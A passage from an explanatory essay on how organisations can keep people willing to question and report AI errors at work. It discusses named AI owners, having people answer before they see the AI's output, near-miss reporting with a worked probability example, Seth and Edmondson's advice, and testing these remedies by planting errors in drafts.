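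On the other hand, giving the AI an owner could discourage people from criticizing it. If everyone knows that the forecasting agent belongs to a particular colleague, criticizing it could become nearly as awkward as criticizing that colleague. Owners may also hide the AI's faults if they expect to take the blame.

How the organisation treats the owner is therefore likely to matter more than the title. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that she lets students use language models for homework but penalises false citations and misinformation, which gives them a good reason to check. At work, however, the same penalty would also discourage an owner from reporting an error that nobody else had found. Organisations would do better to judge owners on how quickly they investigate and fix reported faults than on how few faults there are.

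An organisational chart doesn't show that the person assigned to oversee an AI has the time, knowledge or power to overrule it. Yet IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies asked to document human oversight often point to such a chart and assume that it is enough. Cummings also recommends that every organisation whose AI could cause harm appoint a chief AI officer. That might help coordination, but a clerk who doubts one payslip is unlikely to raise it with a senior executive.

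### Answering before the AI does

People could also write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. If the analyst who estimated 935 had done this, the manager would have learned about the disagreement before praising the AI's forecast.

The evidence is indirect, because no experiment described so far randomly varied whether people answered first and then counted how often they objected. In the pilot-selection experiment by Zercher and colleagues, teams with a partly informed chatbot succeeded only if a member had privately preferred the right candidate beforehand. This suggests that an independent view is valuable if the person still holds it when the discussion starts, but it doesn't show that writing the view down helps them keep it.

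Another reason to try answering first is that mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. If this holds outside the experiment, answering first makes it less risky to disagree with the AI, as well as easier to form a different view.

People can still abandon a correct first answer, and this kind of check only works when they can produce an answer in a reasonable time. A doctor can read a scan and an analyst can estimate next spring's sales, but nobody will write a 40-page report just to compare it with the AI's. For long documents, reviewers could instead write down a few things they expect to find, such as the rough total or the three main risks, and look for them in the draft. That would take minutes, but nobody seems to have tested whether it catches more errors.

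Organisations should also collect the first answers privately. If people announce them in turn, a junior employee who speaks after the boss is under much the same pressure with or without an AI.

### Reporting near misses

UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a public AI tool to draft a sensitive message about someone's performance. The AI invents a detail of company policy. She notices, rewrites the message and tells nobody, so no incident appears in the records. The article is an opinion piece and the example is only an illustration, but her silence is understandable, because she has fixed the problem and a report would reveal that she used a public tool for a confidential matter.

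A near miss with AI may be more worth reporting than an ordinary slip, because the same system can make the same mistake for many people. Suppose an assistant gives ten clerks the same wrong pay rate, and each has a 60% chance of noticing. If clerks who notice report it as rarely as Edmondson and Tucker's nurses reported failures, 7% of the time, each clerk has a 4.2% chance of reporting the fault. The chance that the company hears about it from at least one of them is

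1 − (1 − 0.042)¹⁰ = 35%.

If they report it 40% of the time, the chance rises to 94%. The clerks may not act independently, and a shared belief that reports are pointless could stop all ten from reporting. But when a fault affects many people, a moderate increase in reporting can make it very likely that at least one person speaks up.

The evidence that near-miss reports improve work with AI is again indirect. In Edmondson's study, the better hospital units had higher rates of detected near misses, but the study can't show that reporting made them better. It does seem clear that incentives can discourage reports. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned at the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. A company that gives its teams a target for fewer AI errors could get fewer reports without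 any change in the number of errors.

A report also has to be easy to file. Like the incomplete first report that Article 73 allows, it could leave out the cause and consist of two lines and a copy of the AI's original output. The company would have to decide whether to punish someone who reports a near miss with a tool they weren't supposed to use. If it does, it will mostly hear about near misses with approved tools, where the risk may be lower.

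### What Seth and Edmondson recommend

Seth and Edmondson recommend more broadly that leaders treat the introduction of AI as something for the whole team to learn from. They advise leaders to encourage experiments, show curiosity, admit their own mistakes, set up procedures for "intelligent failure" and preserve human connection. *Why Psychological Safety Matters More In AI-Enabled Teams*, which summarises the advice, explains part of the reasoning. People can't challenge an AI as they would a colleague, so it is harder to learn why an error happened and how to prevent the next one.

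This extends Edmondson's long-running research on human teams, and its emphasis on human connection fits the evidence on newcomers who ask an AI instead of colleagues. But it is advice, not a trial result, and Manzoor and colleagues' review of software teams found only limited evidence for such practices in general.

Edmondson uses "intelligent failure" only for a failure that follows from a thoughtful experiment in unfamiliar territory, such as when a team tries an AI on a new kind of contract, limits the risk and finds that it doesn't work. The term doesn't cover a clerk who sends out 40 payslips without looking at them. Yet the company needs to hear about the payslips more urgently, so its procedures have to make it safe to report careless mistakes as well as intelligent failures. Carelessness can still have consequences, but a clerk who reports it the same morning should clearly be better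 off than one who waits for someone else to find it.

The advice also aims mainly to make people feel safer, but safety is more closely related to silence than to voice. A manager who followed all of it could still discourage the analyst from objecting by never changing a forecast in response to an objection. The simplest addition would be to tell people what happened to each concern they raised, including the ones that turned out to be wrong.

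A company could test any of these remedies by planting errors in documents, as Wiles and colleagues did. It could put 50 harmless errors into AI drafts, randomly give some teams a named owner or a near-miss form, and make sure that someone removes any remaining errors before the drafts go out. Because it would know where every planted error was, it could count how many errors people raised and how many were corrected. It could then ask reviewers privately which errors they had noticed but not mentioned, since those would never appear in the reports.
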